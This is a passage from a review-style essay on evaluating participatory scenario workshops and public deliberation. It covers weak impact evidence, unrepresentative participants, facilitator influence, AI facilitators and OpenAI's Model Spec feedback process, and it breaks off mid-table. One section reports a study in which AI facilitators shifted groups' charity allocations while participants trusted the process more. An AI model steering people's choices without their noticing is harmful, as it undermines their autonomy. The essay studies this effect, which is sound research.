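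| Evidence of impact | Within a year: 3 formally evaluated cases | Within a year: 20 other cases | After a year: 2 formally evaluated cases | After a year: 15 other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

In the main text, the researchers count seven cases with strong evidence, five of them formally evaluated. There were only three formal evaluations, so they seem to have counted two cases twice, once for each period, and the correct total is probably five. They define a long-term impact as a new policy or strategy that people put into practice because of the exercise. So even the two strong long-term results are about decisions and do not establish that a forest or fishery is in better condition.

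Both of those results come from formally evaluated cases. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues infer that formal evaluation might have revealed deeper effects elsewhere. They have a point, because a team that never looked for long-term effects could not have found any, and its "no evidence" is not a sign of failure. The pattern is also unlikely to be a coincidence. If the two strong results had fallen at random among the 17 cases, the probability that both would land on the two evaluated ones is

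$$\frac{1}{\binom{17}{2}} = \frac{1}{136}$$

But this calculation treats the two cases as independent, and they weren't. The same two researchers, Erin Bohensky and James Butler, contributed both the Indonesian case and the Papua New Guinean one. The cases also have identical scores in the statistical comparison of methods, so they are closer to one observation than to two.

It is also possible that the evaluated projects really were more effective, for reasons that have little to do with scenarios. Goodspeed describes the work in Indonesia and Papua New Guinea as a project with three phases. The first phase, which included the scenario workshops, prepared the participants. The later phases were meant to put policies and programmes in place and then carry out measures to adapt to change. A project that can afford all this can also afford an evaluation, and one would expect it to achieve more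 than a few one-day workshops would, so the result doesn't show how much the scenarios contributed.

The evaluation was not very demanding either. Goodspeed reports that evaluators asked 17 participating stakeholders to rate things like learning, trust and new institutional arrangements. He likes the method because it is efficient, but notes that it lacks the detail needed to check the answers. All three formal evaluations in the table found strong evidence, which is a little worrying because if evaluations of this kind nearly always come out well, doing more of them would produce more reports of success whether or not the exercises had worked.

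The published data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Fourteen of the 23 teams described their resources as extensive, but the appendix does not identify them, so nobody can compare the evaluated and unevaluated projects among them. A better test would be to choose some of the 15 unevaluated cases at random and send outside evaluators to look for changes in policy. Until someone does this, the long-term effect of those exercises is unknown and should not be assumed to be positive. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues concede that they cannot substantiate broad claims about impact.

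### What would be adequate evidence?

The evidence has to be at the same level as the claim. A good survey may be enough to support a convener's claim that participants learned, but a survey of satisfied participants is almost irrelevant to a claim that the public shaped a policy. Goodspeed recommends surveys before and after a project for individual learning, documents and interviews for changes in policy, and official data from at least five years later for a plan's wider goals. Applying these recommendations to the four levels, and adding a comparison to each, gives roughly the following.

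| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants learned | Answers to the same questions before and after | Similar people who did not take part, or who used another method | At the start and end of the whole process, and some months later |
| Relationships changed | Who contacts, trusts or works with whom | The same ties before the process | A year or more later |
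| Decisions changed | Plans, laws, budgets and interviews with those responsible | What the decision-maker intended before the process | After the next real opportunity to decide |
| Conditions improved | Public data, such as water quality | Similar places that had no such process | Five years or more later |

Most of the existing studies lack these comparisons, which don't always require an experiment. Researchers could compare a lake town with a similar town nearby, though one pair of towns would not prove much. The Stanford poll on Colorado's AI act had control groups, so its evidence on changes of opinion is stronger than that of nearly all the scenario exercises. The control groups don't show whether the poll affected the act.

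An outside evaluator would help at every level, preferably one whose future contracts don't depend on favorable findings. So would committing, before the results are known, to publish the evaluation. According to the European Environment Agency, Harries found that most case studies of scenario planning in business describe a single case and report success. Accounts of failure are too rare for a reader to estimate how often exercises fail. One is Hodgkinson and Wright's 2002 paper on their own unsuccessful attempt with a company's senior managers, who faced such bleak options that they avoided engaging with the scenarios.

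The most useful evidence of whether an exercise changed a decision is a record of what the decision-maker would have done without it. Interviews afterwards are a poor substitute, since officials may honestly believe they had always favoured a popular proposal, or may credit the public with a choice they had already made. A convener can easily create such a record by publishing its draft decision, with reasons, before the exercise begins.

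## Who takes part, and whom can they speak for?

If a workshop changes a decision, people who were not there may want to know what entitled the participants to speak for them. There are three possible answers, and organisers often give one while relying on another.

A group may represent a population by resembling it, so that women, tenants and people over 70, for example, make up roughly the same share of both. It may instead include at least one person for each way the decision could help or hurt someone, however few people it affects that way. Or the people affected may authorise someone to speak for them, usually by electing or appointing a representative they can later replace.

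In the invented lake town, fifty residents chosen by lot would roughly resemble the county. A meeting of the water manager, the upstream farmer, the bait-shop owner and the head of the owners' association would cover many of the interests, but one of the four would own shoreline, while hardly anyone in the county does. If the owners elected the head of their association, she can promise on their behalf to keep the boat ramp open until the court rules. The farmer can make promises only about her own use of fertiliser, even if the organisers have listed her under "agriculture".

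### Who came to the workshops

*Enabling gender and social inclusion in climate and agriculture policy and planning* (*Climate Policy*, 2023) compares 15 scenario processes in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, which held 27 workshops in all. Research centres in CGIAR, an international partnership on food and farming, ran or supported the processes between 2014 and 2021, often to help a government draft or review a policy. Women made up at least half the participants in two processes and between 10% and 40% in ten others.

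These shares are approximate. Some participant lists did not record gender, so the researchers used Genderize.io, software that guesses gender from first names. Most lists also mixed organisers and facilitators with the participants. A meeting of 27 male participants and three female facilitators would therefore count as 10% women.

The researchers interviewed ten people, nearly all of them workshop coordinators or facilitators, about how this had happened. Some of the ten also co-wrote the article, which could bias their answers, but this is less of a concern than usual because the answers don't flatter them. When choosing participants, they had mostly focused on other things. They counted diversity by sector or department, so a list could look varied even if everyone on it was an older man. They recruited through the existing contacts of governments and CGIAR centres, especially in countries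 where they had done little work before. They also wanted senior people, and in many of these countries older men hold most senior posts. A training course for Cambodian climate negotiators, which invited more junior officials, had younger participants and a better gender balance.

Government partners often had a say in who was invited because they had requested the workshop. In Honduras, the partners themselves wanted to invite farmers' representatives, but partners elsewhere preferred to keep the meeting exclusive. Bad relations between a government and civil society groups could also affect who came. Organisers can't easily refuse such a partner, since a government that requested the exercise is more likely to feel that it owns the results.

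Other reviews describe similar groups of participants. Nalau and Cobb (2022), in *The strengths and weaknesses of future visioning approaches for climate change adaptation*, examined 62 cases and found that most mainly involved formal decision makers and that few reported properly on gender, age or diversity. According to *Enabling gender and social inclusion in climate and agriculture policy and planning*, they also found that information about how organisers had selected participants was mostly unavailable. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether a group was meant to resemble a population, cover the interests in a dispute or do neither.

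The 42 mountain studies that Thorn and colleagues reviewed were better documented, and 81% described participants' social background. Government officials took part in 57% of the studies, but municipal bodies, community councils and Indigenous organisations, counted together, took part in only a third. Two studies dealt with gender equality.

The study sites were also unevenly spread across regions. Europe has 8% of the world's mountain population but had 64% of the sites, while East Asia has 30% of the population but had 4% of the sites. Central and South America had none. Thorn and colleagues included only publications in English, which may explain part of this imbalance. They excluded only three suitable studies because of language, but they also searched with English terms, so they may have missed many others.

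*Towards improved participatory scenario methodologies in the Arctic* (Nilsson, Carson and colleagues, 2021) concludes that participatory methods in the Arctic have tended to favour people who already have resources and a public voice. This conclusion is based on the researchers' experience, not on a count. *The power of place-based Future Visioning* (Comelli, Samm-A and colleagues, 2025) still describes exercises of this kind as mostly led by governments or powerful stakeholders.

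### Why presence was not enough

A group can take part in an exercise and find almost none of its concerns in the finished scenarios. The best evidence on how this happens comes from *Participatory scenario planning and climate change impacts, adaptation and vulnerability research* (Flynn, Ford and colleagues, 2018), which reviewed 43 Arctic studies and recorded the stages at which community members had contributed.

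| Stage | Done with community members | Done without them | Not done, or not evident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering local background | 29 | 5 | 9 |
| Identifying drivers of change | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| Creating the scenarios | 14 | 20 | 9 |
| Reviewing the scenarios | 24 | 4 | 15 |
| Identifying options | 27 | 4 | 12 |
| Rating the options | 11 | 0 | 32 |

Communities mostly supplied facts at the beginning and suggestions at the end. In 20 of the 34 studies that created scenarios, other people wrote the storylines in between, which determined what could be discussed afterwards. For example, a hunter might tell an interviewer about thin ice, then receive a scenario about shipping routes and only be able to suggest ways of living with ships. Only 14% of the studies involved the community in five or six stages.

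Flynn and colleagues describe a project in northern Canada where researchers had planned to write the scenarios with the community, but ended up writing them themselves for lack of time, money and local capacity.

Studies in Africa show the same pattern. In *African futures*, Chibwe, Terry and colleagues (2024) reviewed 68 cases. Of these, 82% used the knowledge of Indigenous and local people, but only 41% included these people in creating the scenarios; 56% did not include them, and the rest were unclear. They had looked specifically for studies that involved local people or their knowledge, so participation is probably lower still in African scenario work as a whole.

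Researchers based only outside Africa led 41 of the studies (60%). Local people helped create the scenarios in 16 of these, compared with 10 of the 18 studies led from African institutions. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few studies it could easily be chance.

Scenarios that local people had helped create were also more likely than others to cover governance (82% against 58%), water (82% against 61%) and climate change (71% against 45%). Food and farming were about equally common in both groups. This suggests that who writes the scenarios affects which topics they cover, although teams that invite local people may also start with broader questions.

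Even people in the room when the group writes the stories may struggle to get a concern into them. One organiser interviewed for *Enabling gender and social inclusion in climate and agriculture policy and planning* tried to keep the list of drivers to between 10 and 15 and found that adding gender and social exclusion quickly made it unmanageable. In another process, the imagined futures were so bad that participants gave gender equality a low priority. Where a government had already drafted its policy, the sections were fixed, and women and young people tended to be mentioned in general statements about vulnerable groups.

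Discussion went better when someone could connect the subject to a practical detail. Participants in one workshop discussed a method of farming without ploughing, in which farmers dig holes by hand. They began to talk about what this would mean for households with elderly or disabled members, which the technical staff had not considered. Someone who knows such households can raise this kind of point without being a woman or disabled, while a female economist from the capital may know very little about women who farm two acres. The share of women among participants is worth recording, but it is a weak measure of whether anyone will speak up for women who are not there.

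Differences in power can also keep a concern out of the results. Johansson (2021), in *Participatory futures thinking in the African context of sustainability challenges*, reviewed 23 studies with an average of 27 participants. Most mixed farmers or villagers with officials and experts, and most sought a compromise. Johansson argues that the weaker side tends to lose its aims in such a compromise. She bases this on the wider literature on participation and did not compare the scenarios of mixed and separate groups, but some of her cases fit the argument. In a livestock exercise in Ethiopia and Burkina Faso, participants described how people would keep animals in the future, and livestock experts then adjusted these visions to make them "more realistic". In Mozambique, organisers asked district officials to comment on the results but did not ask the village officials who had also taken part.

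A high rating for participation doesn't mean that a study involved a wide range of people. Johansson gave the same rating to one study that involved only experts and another that included farmers and members of associations for women and disabled people, because the rating scales she used measure how people take part, not who they are. Flynn and colleagues single out a project on Alaska's national parks as highly participatory, but its researchers noticed that when most of a group came from one kind of organisation, the group came up with less varied options and people deferred to the park officials.

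The scenario method itself can discourage some people from speaking. Flynn and colleagues report that some Inuit consider it arrogant to predict what animals will do, and that people in some Indigenous cultures are reluctant to discuss a bad future in case their words help bring it about. Someone who holds this belief may say very little when a workshop organiser asks for a bleak scenario, and the organiser could easily mistake the silence for agreement. Some Arctic projects asked people about their hopes instead, or had Inuit artists draw the scenarios.

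### Consulting people separately

One remedy is a parallel consultation, in which organisers meet a group by itself and bring its views to the main workshop. The Zero Hunger, Zero Emissions project in Bangladesh did this with rural youth. According to Climate Tribune (2018), the project involved the University of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, the Bangladeshi climate research centre ICCCAD and two branches of the charity Oxfam. Environmental Change Institute's *Zero Hunger Zero Emissions* describes the aim as a debate that would include people "who often have least voice". A partner organisation that worked on gender and social inclusion, and already had contacts in civil society, found suitable participants and arranged the side meetings. The organisers then fed the results into the national workshop.

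Costa Rica consulted groups of elderly people when it reviewed its national climate pledge in 2020. The organisers also hired a specialist in gender and social inclusion. Because of the pandemic, they held many of the consultations online. This let more people join, but only if they had an internet connection and knew how to use it, which may have excluded some elderly people.

Neither example has a published cost, but the money would fairly clearly have to cover finding the participants, running extra meetings and writing up the results before the main workshop. Nilsson and colleagues add travel for people from remote places and, sometimes, pay for their time. Chibwe and colleagues write from their own experience that several in-depth workshops in remote areas are often too expensive even for well-funded projects. The Bangladeshi project avoided some of this work because its partner already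 had the contacts, presumably built up over years and paid for by someone else.

Marty (2021), in *Foresight as a mechanism for inclusion*, reports that side consultations had positive effects in several of the CGIAR processes. The *Climate Policy* article came from the same research, so the two aren't independent evidence, and both rely heavily on what organisers said. A better test would be to check whether the young Bangladeshis' main concerns appear in the national scenarios, and then in any policy that followed.

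Parallel consultation also means that the young people are not in the room when an official from the capital objects to their proposal, and whoever presents it may give it up more readily than they would. A project in Morocco dealt with this by holding separate workshops and then bringing the groups together. In Zimbabwe, organisers started with local farmers, then moved on to district experts and finally national officials. Many of the farmers were women, because men had left to find work. But the organisers chose the national participants for their influence and expertise, and concluded afterwards that they should have involved more civil society organisations.

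Designers of citizens' assemblies have started trying something similar. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) describes EU-CIEMBLY, a European research project with three pilot assemblies. In Colchester, England, affected communities helped set the agenda. Another pilot creates a separate space for people from across Europe who are deeply affected by housing insecurity. The project warns that an assembly can be demographically diverse and still not hear its most disadvantaged members, but it has not yet shown that its own pilots do better.

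### The arithmetic of small groups

Suppose that 2% of the people in the lake county depend on fish they catch themselves. If organisers draw 50 residents at random and all of them come, they can expect one such person on average. The probability that there will be none is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

The probability of exactly one is about 0.37. Almost three times out of four, the assembly would have either nobody who depends on the fish or one person who has to explain it alone. A random sample of 29 people, the number who finished the Snohomish County assembly, would miss a group of this size 56% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one member, the organisers would need to draw 149 people.

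Most people who are invited to take part don't accept, and someone with two jobs is probably less likely to accept than someone who has retired. Organisers can reserve places for a small group, as they do to balance age and sex, but only if they have thought of the group beforehand and know how to find its members.

A sample of 1,000 would include about 20 people who depend on the fish, and would almost never miss them altogether. But 20 is too few to estimate their opinions precisely. If 12 of the 20 supported a proposal, support among all such people could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

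The 20 may also never meet. If organisers split the 1,000 at random into discussion groups of eight, each of the 20 would have an 87% chance of being the only one of them in their group. In an online vote without discussion, they would not meet.

The scoring method used for Anthropic's public constitution would not have protected them either. Suppose each of the two groups that Polis found had 500 members, and all 20 people rejected a statement that the other 980 accepted. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates would still give about 0.96, far above the cut-off of 0.723. The method protects minorities large enough for the software to treat as a group, which the 20 are not.

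### Whom can an AI panel speak for?

The participants in the large AI consultations were not representative of everyone the models affect. Anthropic screened out people who had neither read about nor discussed generative AI, so its participants could at best speak for Americans who already knew something about it.

OpenAI's participants all had to read English. In Mexico, this must have favoured people with more schooling and probably more money, so the Mexican participants may have had more in common with the Americans than most Mexicans do. OpenAI let people write in their own language, which made it easier for them to explain themselves but didn't bring in anyone who couldn't read the prompts.

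Online recruitment leaves out people without reliable internet access, and survey companies mostly reach people who have signed up to answer surveys. This doesn't necessarily distort the answers to a given question, but researchers can't tell from the sample how the missing people would have answered.

Stanford's forum on agents included only the United States and India, which have more than a fifth of the world's population, so its results give no evidence about people elsewhere. A random global sample would represent large countries more reliably than small ones. Bangladesh has about 2% of the world's people, so a randomly chosen global assembly of 50 would leave it out about a third of the time, while a sample of 1,000 would include about 20 Bangladeshis. Even the larger sample would more likely than not include no one from Costa Rica.

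AI affects many people who don't use it. An employer may use a model to sort job applications from people who have never used a chatbot, and a caller to 911 does not choose the software that answers. AI also affects children, whom adult panels leave out. Anthropic's filter removed some of the people most likely to be affected by AI without using it. The Snohomish County assembly and the Montréal project did more to represent these interests by working through local organisations.

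Almost no participants were authorised to speak for other people. Nobody elected the people who ranked OpenAI's answers, and they could speak only for themselves. The elected council's support gave the Snohomish County assembly some official standing, but did not authorise the 29 residents to represent anyone else.

Whom participants can speak for matters most when a group has a right to decide or to take part in a decision. Flynn and colleagues point out that Indigenous peoples in the Arctic are rightsholders, not merely stakeholders, because agreements such as the Nunavut Land Claims Agreement give them a right to participate in decisions. An organiser cannot satisfy such a right by including a few Indigenous people in a random sample. For example, if a developer wanted to know whether its model may retell a people's sacred stories, twenty randomly sampled members of that people could give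 their opinions but could not give permission on its behalf.

### Drawing lots or seeking people out

The strongest argument for random selection is that it stops the organisers from choosing who attends. The causes of exclusion in the CGIAR workshops, such as reliance on familiar contacts, a preference for senior staff and a ministry that wanted a closed meeting, all depend on someone choosing the participants. A lottery also brings in people nobody would have thought to invite and, if enough of them come, gives some idea of how common an opinion is.

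Choosing participants by lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, however much they stand to lose. Fifty residents could readily vote to ban fishing in a lake if none of them depended on it. Seeking out affected people helps prevent this, because they know things about their situation that others would have to guess. But the organisers then decide who counts as affected, and they will most easily find people who already belong to an organisation. Even moving accounts from ten participants also don't show how many other people have the same problem.

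The better choice depends on how unequally a decision affects people. Almost anyone who uses a chatbot can judge whether its tone is irritating, so a large random sample of users would be adequate. But an automated 911 operator may work well for most callers and fail someone who has a stutter, speaks little English or is having a stroke. Before anyone writes the scenarios or the statements to vote on, organisers would need to find people who have had trouble being understood on the phone. If these people join later, they will be in much the same position as the Arctic communities that commented on other people's stories.

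## How much do organisers and facilitators shape the answers?

Suppose the organisers in the invented lake town have recruited a woman who lives on the fish she catches. They still choose the question she answers and the drivers she ranks. A facilitator decides when she has talked for long enough, and someone else writes down their interpretation of what she said. The organisers can change the result at any of these points, often without noticing.

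Organisers and facilitators inevitably have some influence on the answers, since a workshop without a question, a timetable or a chair would produce very little. The important question is whether another team would have got different answers from the same people. Testing this by running a whole exercise twice would be expensive, so most of the evidence comes from organisers' accounts of their own work and from experiments on other kinds of group discussion.

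### The question and the options

*Complexity, ambiguity, and the boundaries of the future*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Waterloo in Canada (Lazurko, 2023), examines the earliest choices in designing a scenario process. It identifies ten boundary judgments about what to include in the system under study and what to leave out. Each one limits the future conditions and values that can appear in the finished scenarios. For example, if the organisers of the lake exercise draw the boundary at the shoreline, the scenarios can include fertiliser entering the water but not farmers upstream changing their methods. The group is then unlikely to discuss paying those farmers to change.

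People who read the finished scenarios usually can't see these boundaries. Lazurko therefore recommends that researchers examine each judgment openly, before the exercise or afterwards. The framework is based on existing literature and published cases. It shows where a choice could matter, but does not measure how much a different choice would have changed the scenarios.

The organisers' values can also limit the answers. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues note that most of the 23 exercises they compared were sustainability research, and that the researchers tended to assume the field's values without stating them. In eight of the exercises, the scenarios combined two main factors, and all eight sets contrasted some version of conservation or careful management with unrestrained growth. Participants may have thought that their future depended on this choice. But it is also the choice one would expect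 conservation researchers to come up with, and the published results don't show which explanation is right.

Duckett, McKee and colleagues (2017), in *Scenario planning as communicative action*, are unusually frank about their own choices. In 2013 they ran workshops on the future of cattle farming, and in 2014 on the future of sheep farming, for EPIC, an animal disease research centre funded by the Scottish Government. They later compared the exercise with what the philosopher Jürgen Habermas calls an ideal speech situation, a discussion in which everyone affected can take part and has the same chance to speak, nobody hides relevant information, and people are persuaded only by the better argument. Habermas accepts that real discussions can only approximate this, so an exercise that falls short has not necessarily failed. The comparison is subjective, because the researchers relied on their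 own notes and reflections.

Workshop participants considered what the industry would look like in 2040 and how resilient it would be to livestock disease. The researchers had prepared a list of drivers before the participants arrived. Participants ranked the drivers and added several more, so they had some control at this stage. But the method then required three drivers as axes (the lake town's table had two), and the researchers oversaw the choice. When participants in the sheep workshop proposed climate change as an axis, the researchers rejected it because they thought it had the wrong properties.

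Climate change still appeared in the stories as a driver, and the other axes generally matched what participants wanted. The researchers may also have been right on technical grounds, since an axis has to be something that could go either way. But the scenarios were not designed to show how sheep farming would fare under more or less climate change, which is presumably what the participants wanted to know. Someone who read only the finished scenarios could easily conclude that Scottish sheep farmers didn't consider climate change very important.

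### Running the discussion

Members of the research team facilitated the workshops in 21 of the 23 exercises that Oteros-Rozas and colleagues compared. Four teams hired independent facilitators, so at least two used both. Fourteen teams gave their facilitators some training. A researcher who facilitates knows the subject, but also has a study to finish and often has a view on how the place should be managed.

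Five teams reported that the researchers' authority had biased the process and weakened participants' sense of ownership. Four reported that too much guidance from researchers had made the results repetitive or less original. Both numbers are probably too low, because the teams were assessing themselves and participants rarely say when they are deferring to a researcher.

In Scotland, the facilitators explained some exercises just before starting them. This gave participants less time to plan how to promote a particular interest, but it also meant that only the researchers knew what the day would involve. Duckett and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had tried to manipulate the exercise, so the problem they gave up some openness to prevent may not have existed.

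AI developers have used similar arrangements. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 online workshops in early 2024 in which nine mental health experts helped OpenAI work out how its models should respond to users' mental health queries. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid the experts. OpenAI's researchers or their collaborators set each agenda, and the facilitator came from OpenAI or the outside research team.

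The experts kept looking for ways to try out a rule on a model, so Feng and colleagues built a tool that lets people draft rules together and immediately see how a model behaves under them. They tested it with 22 experts in mental health and law. The rules these experts wrote were more novel relative to existing behaviour documents than rules from a baseline condition. With a tool like this, participants depend less on organisers' examples, although the company still decides what to ask about.

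### Experiments with discussion leaders

An organiser's account can't show what would have happened under a different organiser. To find out, researchers have to assign discussion leaders, or the opinions those leaders express, at random. The experiments that do this are not scenario exercises, so they show how a leader can affect a discussion, but not how often this happens in scenario workshops.

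*The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) examines a national discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. The organisers selected discussion leaders at random from a pool of civil society leaders and public officials, and some leaders ran more than one group. According to a summary of the results in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013), differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes, and opinions moved towards the leaders' own preferences.

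The figure of a third is hard to interpret by itself. If each leader runs only a few groups, some differences between groups that would have arisen anyway will look like differences between leaders. The movement towards the leaders' own preferences is stronger evidence of their influence. Humphreys and colleagues recorded these preferences a week after the discussions, so leaders could have picked up their opinions from their groups. The researchers think this unlikely, because the leaders would have had to be both very persuasive and very easily persuaded.

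These leaders held their own opinions, whereas Spada and Vreeland assigned the opinions at random. They studied 107 students in a politics course at Yale in 2007, who were deciding on their own coursework and did not know they were in an experiment. The students spent 15 minutes in 24 groups of four to six, discussing whether to write three short papers or one short and one long. They then voted by secret ballot, and the majority's choice was binding on the whole class.

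Each group's moderator was a graduate student who read out three scripted statements. In some groups the statements were neutral, and in others they favoured one of the options. The partisan moderators could otherwise only nod or shake their heads, and they said afterwards that the script had left them feeling paralysed.

In the groups with neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for the long paper. Support was about 20 points higher where the moderator argued for it. Moderators who argued for the three short papers, which 83% already supported, added 14 points, but this estimate is much less certain. The students then discussed their exams. With neutral moderators, 94% voted for the same option, and a moderator who argued against it reduced its support by about 20 points. Spada and Vreeland acknowledge that the students may have been easier to persuade than older people. The students may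 also have deferred to a graduate student who seemed to know what the course required.

Other studies have found no such effect. Farrar and colleagues (2009), cited by Spada and Vreeland, found no robust difference in opinions between groups with active and passive moderators. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters to discuss what their country should do with its natural gas revenues. The discussions changed some opinions, such as by increasing support for independent oversight of the money, but the researchers found no evidence that facilitators or other group members had caused these changes.

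These results are compatible with the Yale experiment. Farrar's moderators did not express opinions. The Tanzanian facilitators presumably didn't either, since one of the researchers was James Fishkin, who developed Deliberative Polling, and its moderators are supposed to be neutral. Moderators seem able to move a group a good deal when they take sides, but may hardly affect its opinions otherwise. Researchers who facilitate their own scenario workshops are somewhere in between, because they judge which axes will work even if they never argue for a particular future.

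### Why 144 participants may count as 69

People who have spent a day in the same group have heard the same arguments from the same people, so their answers tend to be more alike than those of strangers. Each extra member therefore adds less than one person's worth of information. Statisticians express this as a design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC}$$

Here *m* is the number of people in each group, and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of people answering independently who would provide the same amount of information.

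Suppose a convener brings together 144 people in 12 groups of 12, and the ICC is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1, so the 144 people provide about as much information as 69 independent people. With this ICC, 12 groups can never provide as much information as more than 120 independent people, however large the groups are, so adding groups is better than enlarging them.

Sharing facilitators across groups reduces the effective sample size further. Suppose four facilitators run three groups each, and people with the same facilitator are as alike as people in the same group. Each facilitator's 36 participants then count as one group, the design effect rises to 4.5, and the 144 people provide only as much information as 32 independent participants. If one team runs every group in the same way, the formula can't measure its influence, because the ICC comes from comparing groups and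 the team would push them all in the same direction.

Spada and Vreeland did not adjust for groups, which they considered unnecessary because they had assigned students to groups at random. But students in the same group shared a discussion and a moderator before they voted. With an average of 4.5 students per group, the 107 students would be equivalent to 79 independent students if the intraclass correlation (ICC) were 0.1, and to 52 if it were 0.3. The effect of arguing for the long paper would probably survive, especially in the analysis that allows for students' earlier preferences, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the published figures.

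### Why facilitators intervene

The most confident speakers will dominate a discussion that has no active facilitator, so removing the facilitator does not remove influence. Spada and Vreeland accept this despite their results, and think moderators need enough power to restrain those speakers. They also cite a study by Pierce, Neeley and Budziak (2008), in which neutral moderators made participants more likely to see the procedure as fair.

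The Scottish researchers had a similar reason for controlling their workshops. Policy officials and representatives of organisations are usually more practised at such meetings than other people, and so more confident. The researchers planned where everyone would sit, including their own team, so that powerful people would not take over the group work. Duckett and colleagues point out that the researchers were also exercising power over the participants by doing this. They defend some of their control by saying that the method was unfamiliar and participants had to finish it in the time available.

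The Yale experiment also tested a rule that needs no judgment from the moderator. In some groups, students could speak for only one minute at a time, and nobody could speak twice until everyone had had the chance to speak. Spada and Vreeland found that this raised the vote for the less popular writing option by 17 points, whichever side the moderator was on. The rule made no significant difference to the vote on exams, perhaps because there was hardly any minority to protect.

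An even-handed rule therefore changed the first vote nearly as much as a biased moderator did, so organisers can't defend a procedure by claiming that it doesn't affect the outcome. A better defence is that people who lost the vote could still accept the procedure as fair if they knew exactly how it worked. That defence would work for equal speaking time but not for a moderator with a secret script.

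### Software as the facilitator

An AI facilitator can facilitate hundreds of small groups at little cost. It can also follow the same instructions in every group, which removes the variation between human facilitators. But if it is biased, it may influence every group in the same direction.

Researchers have mostly tested AI facilitators on tasks with a correct answer. Alsobay and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 1,475 people in 281 groups choose a city for an imaginary sporting event. This was a hidden profile task, in which each member knows things the others don't, and the group can find the best option only by pooling what they know. Some groups had no facilitator, some received a single message asking them to share information, and others had either a human or GPT-4o as facilitator. The AI got the least active members to engage more, and the groups shared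 more information as a result. But neither the human nor the AI facilitators significantly changed what the groups decided.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports better results. Groups with an AI facilitator picked the correct candidate in 52 of 92 cases (56.5%), compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) for groups without one. Two versions of the facilitator did equally well. Each could plausibly have multiplied the odds of a correct choice by anything from 1.15 to more than 6, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that the AI helped than of how much.

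Both experiments used questions whose answers can be checked, and only one found that AI facilitators led to better decisions. Nobody can check the answer to a question about values, such as how willing a chatbot should be to discuss a user's religion. If an AI facilitator changed a group's opinion on such a question, the change alone would not show whether the facilitator had helped people think or had simply pushed them.

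*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), by Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, comes closer to a question of values. The researchers had 879 people, in groups of three, discuss how to divide real money between charities, with $7,200 at stake in all. In the larger of their two studies, each group held three five-minute discussions: one without a facilitator, one with an AI that mainly summarised what people had said, and one with an AI instructed to look out for problems such as premature agreement.

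The researchers mainly set out to test whether AI facilitators increased agreement, and they found no significant increase. The facilitators did shift the share of money going to some charities, by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they found the discussion more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. Participants also trusted the process more in the same conditions where the AI influenced where the money went.

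The 5.5-point shift is the largest of several and comes from an exploratory analysis, so it probably overstates the usual effect. Parisi and colleagues treat each group of three as a single unit when they test for agreement, so they don't wrongly count its members as independent. But they didn't compare the models with human facilitators, who might have steered the groups less. The models were also small for their time and are now about a year old. The results on trust are probably more important than the size of the shift. Conveners often ask participants at the end whether the process felt fair and inclusive, and in this experiment that question would not have revealed the steering.

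### Writing up the results

Oteros-Rozas and colleagues compared 23 exercises. Participants wrote the storylines in ten of them, and the research team wrote them in eight. The research team analysed the results in all 23. Eleven teams asked participants for comments at some point, which gave people a chance to correct mistakes. But where researchers had written the storylines, participants were commenting on somebody else's story, as in many of the Arctic studies.

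Each Scottish exercise took two days, several weeks apart. In between, the researchers added scientific detail to the stories and sent them to participants to check whether they were accurate and plausible. Duckett and colleagues report that this led to little interaction. Participants reviewed the stories on the second day and agreed on a fourth scenario, so they had a real chance to object, but by then they were working from the researchers' version.

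Another problem was that the final reports to the Scottish Government could not say who had proposed what. The workshops had followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This let officials and industry representatives speak freely without committing their organisations.

One proposal was to establish an international laboratory for livestock disease research in Scotland. Duckett and colleagues know that researchers were in the group that discussed it, but the confidentiality rule prevents them from revealing how hard anyone with a direct interest argued for it. Another group, with nobody from the education system present, proposed making epidemiology a core school subject. Both ideas may be good, but an official who reads them as recommendations from a stakeholder workshop can't tell that the first could have benefited some of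 the people who discussed it, or that the second would have created work for people who weren't there. A report could list the kinds of organisation that supported each proposal, as long as the groups were large enough to keep people anonymous.

### From rankings to proposed rules at OpenAI

Participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise never met, so there was no discussion to steer. The company could still influence the results through the material it gave participants and how it interpreted their responses. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts its staff selected shaped the feedback. Models wrote the four candidate answers to each prompt, and participants had to rank one first even if they disliked all four.

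To compare people's rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the Ranker about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI concluded that people largely agreed with the Spec.

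The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI says the document leaves a lot open to interpretation and that a different model might rank the answers differently. It also says the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its reading. That training might lead the model to favour answers people like even where the Spec doesn't call for them, which would make the Spec look more popular than it is.

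OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the largest disagreements into proposed changes.

| | Automated route | Human-led route |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed changes | A reasoning model, after examining the disagreements and participants' reasons | A researcher, after reviewing participants' preferences as a whole |
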